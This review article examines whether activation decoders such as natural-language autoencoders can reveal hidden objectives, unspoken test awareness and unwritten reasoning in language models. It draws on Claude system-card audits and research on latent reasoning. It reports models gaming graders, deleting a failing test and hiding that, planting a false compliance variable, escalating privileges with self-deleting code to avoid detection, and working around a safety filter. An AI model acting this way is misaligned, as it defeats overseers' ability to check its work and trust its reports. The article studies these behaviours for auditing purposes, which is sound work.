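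The agents used the NLA's descriptions to revise their estimates. For example, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for a chatbot in a preliminary run, although MiniLM cannot generate text. An agent estimated the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user explicitly asked for replies in natural language. The descriptions did not mention whether a model can generate text, so the agent correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

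In another run, the NLA misled the agent. Gemma had looked up the goals of a streamer called "xqc", whom the user had not mentioned, copying the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about examples of famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

Errors like this were common enough to cancel the benefits. For Opus, the NLA reduced accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%. When the descriptions didn't mention a cause, the agent tended to conclude that there wasn't one.

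Karvonen and colleagues also had Opus search the NLA's output for explicit statements that the edited feature caused the behaviour. It found one for 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Searching every token, instead of only those the agent had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the agent could infer from the conversation.

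### Why the two tests disagree

Fine-tuning a model for a narrow purpose may leave unusually obvious traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 such models and could usually identify the purpose from activations on unrelated text. They consider these traces artificially strong compared with those of realistic training, and recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning set. An auditor of a Taboo model can look for a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, but this doesn't work for `randomNum`, because "max" and "min" fit the context.

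This probably explains much of the success with secret words, but it is a less convincing explanation for the hidden objective. That model's training was broader, and agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time, so the trace can't have been very obvious.

A better explanation for the result on the hidden objective is that decoders report content, and the two tests require different information. The phrase "known reward model biases" is nearly a full answer to the auditor's question. In the `randomNum` case, a description could include both the parameter names and the wrong range without indicating that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs almost always described both the edited concept and the behaviour but left out the connection. Reconstruction probably doesn't require that connection.

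The connection might also be missing from the activations. A model can answer a prompt without computing what it would have said if the parameters had other names. Bazzani and Mossing found some support for this in a simpler test. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from an NLA description whether the mark had influenced it. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes they made to the NLA helped.

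Karvonen and colleagues also looked for this information by training Qwen3-8B to predict the effects of edits on its own behaviour. It became about as good as Opus 4.8 working from the conversation alone. But Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same claims about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. If Qwen had useful information about its own counterfactual behaviour, it apparently did not learn to use it. This is not conclusive, because Belinda Li and colleagues had found that the same two models had an advantage in predicting themselves in a narrower test with planted hints.

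Finally, the prediction test may be a poor proxy for real audits. Anyone with access to the model can answer the test's questions by running the edit, without a decoder. The test also includes only behaviours whose causes a clean edit can isolate. Decoders are most useful where no such experiment exists, for example when auditors want to know whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected its answer. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that failure on questions with checkable answers is a bad sign for the rest.

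The baseline was also very strong. Opus 4.8 and the other agents are much more capable than the models they were predicting, so they may infer from the text what a weaker reader would need a decoder to find. An auditor of a frontier model would not have this advantage. The results are therefore better evidence about auditing small models than about auditing the most capable ones.

Supporters of NLAs could reply that NLAs are meant to suggest hypotheses, which auditors then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a Claude model's behaviour. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This weakens the claim that researchers needed the NLA to think of the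 cause, although people who already know the cause may describe the behaviour in a way that makes the cause easier to guess.

### Similar activations, different behaviour

Training NLAs by reconstruction assumes that a close match preserves what matters. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) tested a related assumption in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They took stories about moral conflicts and made two versions of each prompt, one suggesting that the story's author was in the wrong. They then trained a small network to edit a model's activations on one version so that the model would behave as it did on the other.

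They compared two training objectives. One made the edited activations match those from the other prompt, and the other made the model's predictions for each next token match. If $D$ is the average difference in predictions without an edit and $L$ is the difference that remains after it, the share of the behaviour recovered is

$$1 - \frac{L}{D}$$

For example, reducing the difference from 0.50 to 0.26 would recover 48%. A negative value means the edit moved the predictions further apart.

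Training on activations matched the activations more closely than training on predictions did, but it matched behaviour less closely. For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, it recovered 20.4% of the difference in predictions, compared with 47.8% for training on predictions. For Gemma-4-E4B, the recovery was negative. Small errors in an activation can evidently have a large effect on behaviour if they lie in directions that later layers use.

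Im and colleagues tested an editing network, not a text decoder, so their result applies to NLAs only by analogy. But NLAs are scored in a similar way, so an NLA with a high FVE could also miss the part of an activation that determines the model's next words. Researchers could check this directly by putting the rebuilt activation back into the model and seeing whether its predictions change.

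## Decoders in the pre-deployment audits of Claude

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it for dangerous behaviour and publishes the results in a report called a system card. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 covers sabotage, awareness of being tested and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Anthropic's researchers have used NLAs in the audits of at least three models: Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody planted a secret in these models, so there is no known correct answer to compare the findings with. The findings are case reports, and the reliability of each depends on how well it was independently checked.

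### Three investigations of Claude Opus 4.6

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on a conversation that ended in a Russian reply. The descriptions presented the user as someone whose first language was really Russian, even before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language. The reply's language appeared long before the reply began, while other foreign languages hardly appeared.

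The researchers suspected that some training examples paired an English translation of a prompt with a reply still in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is the most convincing of the three cases because the check doesn't depend on the decoder. Proving that the faulty examples caused the problem would require retraining without them, though a developer would want to repair them anyway. The NLA's contribution is less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that they would not have known what to ask an activation oracle here, which is probably right. But an auditor without a decoder who saw English questions answered in Russian might well have searched the training data for the same kind of mismatch.

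The second case began with automated tests in which Opus 4.6 ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although it had instructions to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

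They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each active SAE feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 at the tool's result. The graph supports the claim about arithmetic but doesn't settle the claim about intent, which depends on the earlier descriptions not mentioning deception. An NLA can omit much of what an activation encodes, so deception could be missing from the descriptions even if it was encoded.

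In the third case, which was separate from the audit, the model was asked for an odd number, but a reward for even numbers led it to give even answers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions made odd answers more common. The reward never appeared in the model's replies, but it did appear in the NLA's descriptions, along with a suspected alignment test and both possible answers.

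The behaviour is fragile. The share of even answers changes a lot with the size of the reward, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the experiment does not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface, so outsiders can't easily repeat even the first step.

### Counting unspoken suspicions

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Auditors can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but the model may suspect one without writing it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure this unverbalized evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6.

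For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded whether each description referred to a test, and a single positive description flagged the transcript. The grader had to ignore descriptions that mentioned only the subject or format of a task. For SWE-bench, a benchmark of coding problems, "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, but "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader's answers matched theirs 97% of the time. This shows that the grader classifies descriptions as people do, but it doesn't test whether the descriptions are true.

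The researchers applied the procedure to seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 tests, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. The table combines their figures with some from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding problems) | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
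| Ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

Both flagged coding sessions were about designing evaluations, so the descriptions were accurate about the subject even if the model did not think it was being tested. The researchers treated 4% as an approximate noise floor. But with only 50 sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so the rates on several of the tests may not be clearly above the noise floor.

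The percentages also depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough. If each description has an independent probability $p$ of referring to a test, the share of flagged transcripts is

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

A share of 26% then requires $p$ to be only 0.6%, or about one description in 170. At that rate, sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would have flagged 70% of the same transcripts. Real descriptions are not independent, but the example shows that 26% is not the probability that the model believed it was being tested.

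### Changing what the model should suspect

Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measurement changes when the belief should change. The first of their three manipulations was the comparison between tests and ordinary use. The researchers also included ordinary traffic that Anthropic's systems had flagged as harmful or as attempted jailbreaks, because it resembles an alignment test more closely than most conversations do.

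The second manipulation was steering. The steering vector was the difference, at every layer, between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and its activations on a matched prompt without this statement. Adding the vector to the model's activations increased measured awareness on all six tests, and subtracting it reduced measured awareness. This held even for tests of general knowledge and science, where the model never mentioned being tested.

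For the third, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. One original was a formal multiple-choice question about identifying a compound from a spectrum. In the rewrite, a chemist who had just made the compound asked casually which of four candidates it was. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven tests, although several of the differences were within the noise.

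All three results go in the expected direction, so the measure is useful for comparing tests or versions of a prompt. The results don't establish a scale for the measure, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a reading of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

Another possibility is that the verbalizer, rather than the model under study, recognises the test. The first and third manipulations change the text, and the verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6. If an activation encodes a bug in the Django software library, the verbalizer might infer that the bug comes from SWE-bench. Steering does not change the prompt, but the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The verbalizer could therefore have detected the added vector even if it did not change what the model believed.

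The researchers answer that the verbalizer receives one activation at a time, so it has less opportunity to combine clues than a model that rereads the whole conversation. For this reason, they prefer NLAs to asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test, which also relies on the model being honest. This explanation is plausible, but they describe it as speculation. One could test it by giving the NLA an activation that encodes a benchmark's subject, taken from a conversation where the model has good reason to think it is in real use.

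### The blackmail test

One of Anthropic's alignment tests measures whether the model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but an NLA description contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's summary gives this case prominence.

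Across all the blackmail transcripts, however, the NLA flagged fewer cases than the model's own words revealed. Sampling partly explains this, because the responses were thousands of tokens long and the model often mentioned its suspicion only briefly. If a remark takes up 2% of a response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it completely about 36% of the time.

Sampling can't be the whole explanation, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that even descriptions of tokens right beside such a remark did not express awareness. This finding deserves more attention than the quotation, because a model's written suspicion is the closest thing the study has to a known answer, and the decoder failed to detect it. Unspoken suspicions could be missing from the descriptions for the same unknown reason, so a low reading is weak evidence that a model believes a scenario is real.

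### Cheating and concealment in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview applies NLAs to bad behaviour that researchers had already found. In one training task, the instructions forbade macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway and added an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top of its script. Its output never mentioned a grader, but the NLA's descriptions of the variable's tokens included "compliance marker... to signal to potential checkers". An auditor could probably have guessed this purpose from the variable itself, since its name was false and it had no function in the program.

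In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention the deletion in its report. About 10% of the NLA's descriptions referred to a grader, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". However, the system prompt mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the idea of grading was already in the input. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a grader influenced the model's actions in either case.

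In the most alarming episode, an earlier version of the model lacked permission to edit some files during a coding session, so it found a way to run code with higher privileges by inserting it into a configuration file. It designed the inserted code to delete itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model wrote that this would keep later file comparisons clean, but the NLA's output for this step was "cleanup to avoid detection". SAE features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active at the same point. Anthropic reports that it has not observed such cover-ups in the final version.

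The SAE is a useful check on the NLA because its features are simple linear functions of the activation, which leaves less room for fabrication than a language model's descriptions do. But the two methods sometimes disagree. In one case, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, and the model planned to leave a gap where the user could add it. SAE features for secrecy and policy violation were active, while the NLA described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic reconciled the two results by concluding that the model represented the act of getting round a check without regarding it as wrong. That may be true, but an explanation of this kind could reconcile almost any pair of results.

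Similarly, the SAE showed no sign of a grader when the model deleted the test file. Anthropic trusted the NLA because so many of its descriptions mentioned grading, and suggested that the SAE was too small to have learned the concept. An SAE provides only limited support for an NLA's descriptions when auditors count its agreement as evidence but discount its disagreement.

For the card, researchers also measured evaluation awareness by reading one token per turn, the colon after "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its coming response. After removing scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring, they found awareness in 7.6% of turns in automated audits, most of it unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. They found awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns from 465 ordinary coding sessions. Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in real conversations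 with higher stakes, which look more like the audits.

A probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with these results. The card gives four examples that both methods flagged, including a user who tries to buy enriched uranium and one who hints at suicide. These examples were in the top 5% of the probe's scores, and two unrelated methods that flagged 5% and 7.6% of turns would both flag about four turns in a thousand by chance.

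### Thoughts about graders in Opus 4.8

The most systematic use of the method is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's reinforcement learning, rather than starting from suspicious transcripts. They decoded 50 random tokens from each episode, and a classifier based on Claude judged whether the descriptions reflected reasoning about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, they found such reasoning although neither the prompt nor the model's own writing mentioned grading. A second classifier judged 0.5% of all episodes to be exploitative, meaning that the model adapted to the grader at the expense of the intended task. This figure includes episodes in which the prompt mentioned grading.

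Anthropic calls the evidence preliminary. The true rate could be higher because the procedure reads few tokens and the researchers were not fully confident in their classifiers. It could also be lower because of false positives, and the card doesn't report how often the procedure produces them. If one positive description is enough to flag an episode, as in the Opus 4.6 study, a false alarm in one description out of a thousand would by itself flag 5% of episodes. Anthropic has some confidence, from other early experiments, that the NLA did not simply invent the pattern, but the card doesn't describe those experiments. The 5% is an average over training and may not apply to the finished model.

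Decoders alone can't establish whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. To investigate this, Anthropic subtracted vectors for test awareness and related concepts from the model's activations. Opus 4.8 then deceived more, cooperated more with misuse and omitted important information more often, which suggests that some of its good behaviour in tests depends on its suspicion. But subtracting unrelated control vectors had smaller effects in the same direction, and the steering made the output worse in general, so some of the increase in bad behaviour may come from damage to the model.

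### The cost of reading a long transcript

At about 500 tokens per description, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. Fifty descriptions would take only 25,000 tokens but cover just 0.5% of the transcript. At 50 descriptions per episode, 20,000 training episodes would still take half a billion tokens.

Random sampling finds persistent thoughts well but often misses brief ones. Reading only the token before each response takes even less compute, but it misses anything that arises while the model is writing. For broad monitoring of training, Anthropic uses SAE features, which take much less compute. In the Opus 4.8 audit, it flagged transcripts where a chosen feature, such as one for deception, was more active than in 99% of a reference set. In a similar search of transcripts already flagged for bad behaviour, a "missing attachment" feature was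 active while the model described an image that wasn't there.

With the averaging that Bazzani and Mossing tried, a window of 64 tokens reduces the 10,000 descriptions to about 157, but a thought present at only one token makes up 1/64 of the average. Averaging helped to reveal invented records in clerical tasks that Qwen3-8B could not complete because a tool was broken. Widening the window improved detection until it extended beyond the invented passage, then made detection worse. An auditor doesn't know in advance how long a suspicious passage will be, so no single width is safe. Training the NLA on averages helped it find brief signals in wide windows but did not remove the problem.

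### How much the audits rely on decoders

Anthropic gives NLA findings little weight in its overall conclusions. The executive summary of the Opus 4.8 card mentions "concerning hints" about evaluation awareness and reasoning about graders, and describes these as trends worth watching, though their effects on behaviour seemed modest. The card rates overall alignment risk as very low but higher than for models before Mythos Preview, as quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, supports its summary conclusion partly by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had already rated as very low risk.

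This caution is sensible given the error rates, but it means that the decoders have so far supplied only reasons for concern and leads to follow. The reassurance has come from behavioural tests, which a model's unspoken awareness of being tested would undermine. The Opus 4.8 card acknowledges part of this problem, concluding that reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to detect grader awareness.

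An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness and that its evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This dependence is especially strong in the NLA work, where the verbalizer is a copy of the audited model, it learned its style from summaries Claude wrote, and another Claude model classifies its output. The hand-graded descriptions check only the classification step.

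The developer also chose which cases to publish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present investigations in which the decoder gave a useful lead, and readers can't tell how often it gave none or pointed to the wrong cause. It would be fairer to record the decoder's suggestion for every investigation in an audit before anyone checks it, and then publish the share that proved correct.

Bazzani and Mossing write that NLAs are "commonly used" in pre-deployment audits, but both of their examples are Anthropic models, and Anthropic supported their research. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, but the decoder findings in the model's card are Anthropic's own. Outside researchers can use the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, but to repeat the Claude audits they would need access to Claude's activations and to an NLA trained on them.

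## Reasoning that a model never writes out

The strongest language models work through hard problems in writing before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, is some of the best evidence auditors have of what a model is doing, though it doesn't always match the underlying computation. But a model can leave steps out of the text, because it can complete several within one forward pass, a single run through its layers that produces one token. Developers can also build models that pass vectors back to themselves instead of words. Auditors of such a model would have no chain of thought to read and would have to rely on a decoder instead.

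Researchers have studied both cases mostly with mathematics and logic problems, where they can work out the intermediate steps and compare them with a decoder's output.

### Passing on vectors instead of words

After each forward pass, an ordinary language model picks a token, looks up that token's vector and takes it as the next input. This discards most of what the model has just computed. A token carries only about 17 bits, while a vector of 2,048 numbers stored at 16 bits each has room for 32,768. Latent reasoning models skip the token, which makes them cheaper to run and might let them reason better. Two much-studied designs, Coconut and CODI, work as follows:

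1. The model reads the question and a marker that starts the latent reasoning.
2. The last-layer vector at the marker becomes the next input. CODI first passes it through a small extra network.
3. The model repeats this a fixed number of times, typically six.
4. A second marker ends the latent reasoning, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. Coconut starts as a model that writes out every step, and training replaces the written steps with latent ones in stages until no written steps are left. CODI trains one model to reason both in written steps and in latent ones, and pushes its activations just before the answer to match in the two cases. This training may make their latents unusually easy to read.

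### Latent steps that make no difference

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. They used one dataset of arithmetic problems and two of logic puzzles. The puzzles give a long list of rules, such as "Every wumpus is a zhorpus", and ask, for example, whether Tom is a zhorpus. They then ended the latent reasoning early to see whether the answers changed.

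On the logic puzzles, the latent models' answers almost never changed, even with no latent steps. Models that reasoned in writing needed 47% to 98% of their steps before the answer settled. On arithmetic, the latent models needed 23% to 69% of their steps, while models that reasoned in writing needed 91% to 99%.

This result counts against an earlier explanation of Coconut's success, that its vectors let it search many paths through the rules at once. On one of the logic datasets, Coconut with GPT-2 scored 98.0%, while a model trained to answer immediately scored 76.0%. But the second model was not trained on the written solutions. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a single model to answer both with and without latent steps, it scored 94.2% either way. Every puzzle in the other logic dataset can be solved with a shortcut, which is to move repeatedly to the category that the rules mention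 most often.

The model can produce its answer without these latents, but a decoder might well find something in them that looks like a search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore decoded only the arithmetic models.

### Reading the steps of a sum

The decoder was the logit lens, which projects a latent onto the vocabulary. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku, and the model must work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take. For Coconut with GPT-2, the first latent vector had 3 and 10 among its top candidates, and the second had 30 in first place. The fourth had 5 and 8, and the fifth had 40. The model then correctly answered 70.

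To check this at scale, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched backwards from the answer for the steps of a known solution. They counted a number as present if it was among a latent's ten highest-scoring tokens. They found a complete solution for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut with GPT-2, and for 65% to 71% with the other three models. Solutions to unrelated problems appeared at most 8% of the time.

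These rates depend on a generous rule that let the search take a step's inputs from the question as well as from the latents. When the inputs had to be in the latents too, the rates fell to 65% for Coconut with GPT-2 and 8% to 17% for the others. Most of these models therefore visibly store their intermediate results but not the numbers used to compute them. The decoder also did worse on longer problems. For Coconut with GPT-2, it found 99% of two-step solutions but only 38% of five-step ones, even under the generous rule.

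An auditor usually has no known solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that doesn't need one. It takes the highest-scoring whole number in each latent as the result of a step, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests them by changing the question. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and 10 times their total have been given out. The highest-scoring whole number in one latent was 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10.

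| Change to the question | Prediction from 22 − 5 | Prediction from 5 + 22 − 10 | Number in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only the subtraction fits all three results. Comparing the decoded step with these results is a much better check than judging whether it is plausible, because it tests whether the step correctly predicts what the latent will contain under new conditions.

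With Coconut on GPT-2, the method verified a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The rates for wrong answers were up to 62 percentage points lower. Replacing GPT-2 with the larger Llama model lowered Coconut's rates by up to 49 percentage points but hardly changed CODI's.

### Moving an intermediate result to another problem

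In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether a CODI model uses the numbers that the logit lens finds. In a typical problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each of the 8 members recruits 2 more people, for a total of 24. The logit lens found 8 in the third latent vector and 16 in the fifth.

Replacing these vectors with averages from other problems left accuracy unchanged when those problems had the same intermediate value, and lowered it when they had a different one. Changing the fifth vector moved the answer to the one implied by the new value far more often than using a random vector did, though still not very often. The model can partly solve the problem from the question alone, which still points to the original answer.

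To remove this second route, they averaged the question's activations over 50 versions with different numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring only the latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally, and vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well. The latents therefore contain results the model can use, but reading them would miss whatever the model computes directly from the question.

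Cywiński and colleagues warn that larger models trained on broader tasks may be harder to read. Their model learned to reason in words and in vectors at the same time, which probably encouraged it to use similar steps for both. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone, without written solutions to imitate, might develop representations that the logit lens can't interpret. Latent reasoning also helped their model only slightly, raising accuracy on grade-school problems from 36.7% to 41.6%, about the same as written reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a slight loss with the same kind of model. Systems that gain more from latent reasoning may use it in less familiar ways.

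### Competition problems without written steps

In June 2026, researchers tested whether NLAs can reveal reasoning within a single forward pass. They had Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B immediately answer about 900 fairly easy competition problems. Each prompt included ten solved examples and stated the problem five times, which helps the models slightly. The researchers then used the NLAs released for these models to describe the activation at the last token before the answer.

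The researchers first compared each NLA's reconstruction with the average activation over all the problems. For Qwen, the average was closer to the true activations. When they varied only the price of a can of soup in a single problem, the average was closer than the reconstructions from all three NLAs. Gemma's NLA still responded to the price, but its errors were larger than the differences between the variants.

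This can happen even when FVE is high on ordinary text, because activations vary much more there. An NLA with an error of 0.15 can have an FVE of 0.75 on ordinary text, but if activations vary by only 0.10 across versions of one problem, its FVE there is 1 − 0.15/0.10 = −0.5. The NLA can therefore identify a text as being about soup prices but fail to capture the calculation.

Claude Opus 4.7 graded the descriptions. The table covers the 123 easiest problems. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of them. Qwen's NLA did much worse.

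| Content of the description | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Hints at steps leading to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembles a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

One of the best descriptions came when Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It included the slope formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer 2. But the 16% rate represents only seven of 45 problems, and across all the problems Gemma's rate before right answers was 6%.

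### Inventing the reasoning from the problem

Descriptions that resemble reasoning may not come from the model's own steps. A verbalizer that recovers the problem from the activation, as in text inversion, could work out a solution itself. To test how well this could work, the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 some real descriptions and asked it to invent new ones from the problem statements alone. The best of ten invented descriptions produced a reconstruction as accurate as the one from the NLA's own description.

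A single invention was usually worse, and picking the best of ten requires access to the true activation. But that choice conveys at most 3.3 bits, far too few to spell out a calculation. So the NLAs' reconstruction scores can't rule out invented reasoning, although the comparison doesn't prove that the reasoning is invented.

An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B produced more fluent solutions, with clearer signs that it was making them up. Given activations from the problem text, it often wrote a correct solution to a problem that Qwen had got badly wrong. Without those activations, it sometimes solved a different problem. For example, when asked about 128 students in teams of eight, it described dividing 32 people into groups of eight, and the graders rated this reasoning highly.

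The NLAs almost never explained a wrong answer. Gemma made 763 errors, and only two of the descriptions named a mistake that plausibly accounted for the answer. In one of these cases, the problem asked for the smallest $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite, which is 6. Gemma answered 561, and the description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a kind of composite number whose smallest example is 561. Replacing the mention of Carmichael numbers and steering with the difference between the original and edited descriptions changed Gemma's answer to 6.

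Claude Opus 4.7 could guess the same mistake without the description, so the apparent diagnosis may not depend on it. Steering was also a poor test of the diagnosis, because disturbing the activation seems to be enough to correct some wrong answers. On 65 problems chosen as good candidates, steering with the problem's own vector corrected 11 answers, and steering with a vector from a random other problem corrected 10.

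The models may also have done little reasoning. They got more than 80% of the full set wrong, and many of those answers were probably guesses. The NLAs read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, where the model may not yet have computed the answer. In a rough check, a linear probe on Gemma's last layer predicted the first token of the answer about 80% of the time, but a probe on the NLA's layer did no better than always guessing "1".

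### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) may explain which unwritten steps a decoder can put into words. It finds that Claude models keep a small part of their activations in a form that the models can readily verbalize, and that multi-step reasoning depends heavily on this part.

They identify this part with the Jacobian lens. Suppose one nudges an activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The nudge changes the final-layer vectors at that token and at later ones, $t' \geq t$. The lens averages this effect over many tokens and a thousand texts:

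$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the token-scoring matrix $W_U$ gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. An activation that points in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one text.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so unrestricted sums of these directions could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sums of a few directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. They call the set of such sums the J-space. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

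This small part has a large effect on reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal first. "Spider" appears in the lens although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 evaluated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers.

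The lens was built to find words, so finding words with it proves little. For a better test, the researchers obtained vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts, although that part made up only about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space part fixed.

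In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues compare the J-space to the brain's workspace for conscious thought. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory of that workspace, point out that people can also give false accounts of how they reached a decision. In the same commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports independently replicating some of the original paper's findings on an open model.

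### Computation outside the J-space

Models can also use information that isn't in the J-space. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in the right place, but no character count appeared in the lens. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and number words appeared in the lens at twenty positions in the prompt. Changing the count in the J-space changed this answer but not where the model broke its lines.

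A second experiment used a passage in Spanish. Swapping the J-space directions for Spanish and French changed both the model's answer about the passage's language and the famous author it named in that language, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" throughout, though the model could write the language without that representation. The lens can therefore miss information that guides behaviour, and it can show a word that has no role in the task.

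When the researchers removed the strongest J-space directions throughout the middle layers, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text and extract facts from it, but it lost most of its ability to answer questions that required an intermediate step it didn't write out. The removal affected its performance on mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the text stored the intermediate results. This is encouraging for oversight, since hard problems seem to need either written steps or the part of the activation that is easiest to put into words.

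But a harmful computation need not be hard in this sense. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might run outside the J-space, as line-breaking does. Judging by SAE features, most of what lies outside the J-space seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, but a model could still have a harmful intention when the lens detects nothing.

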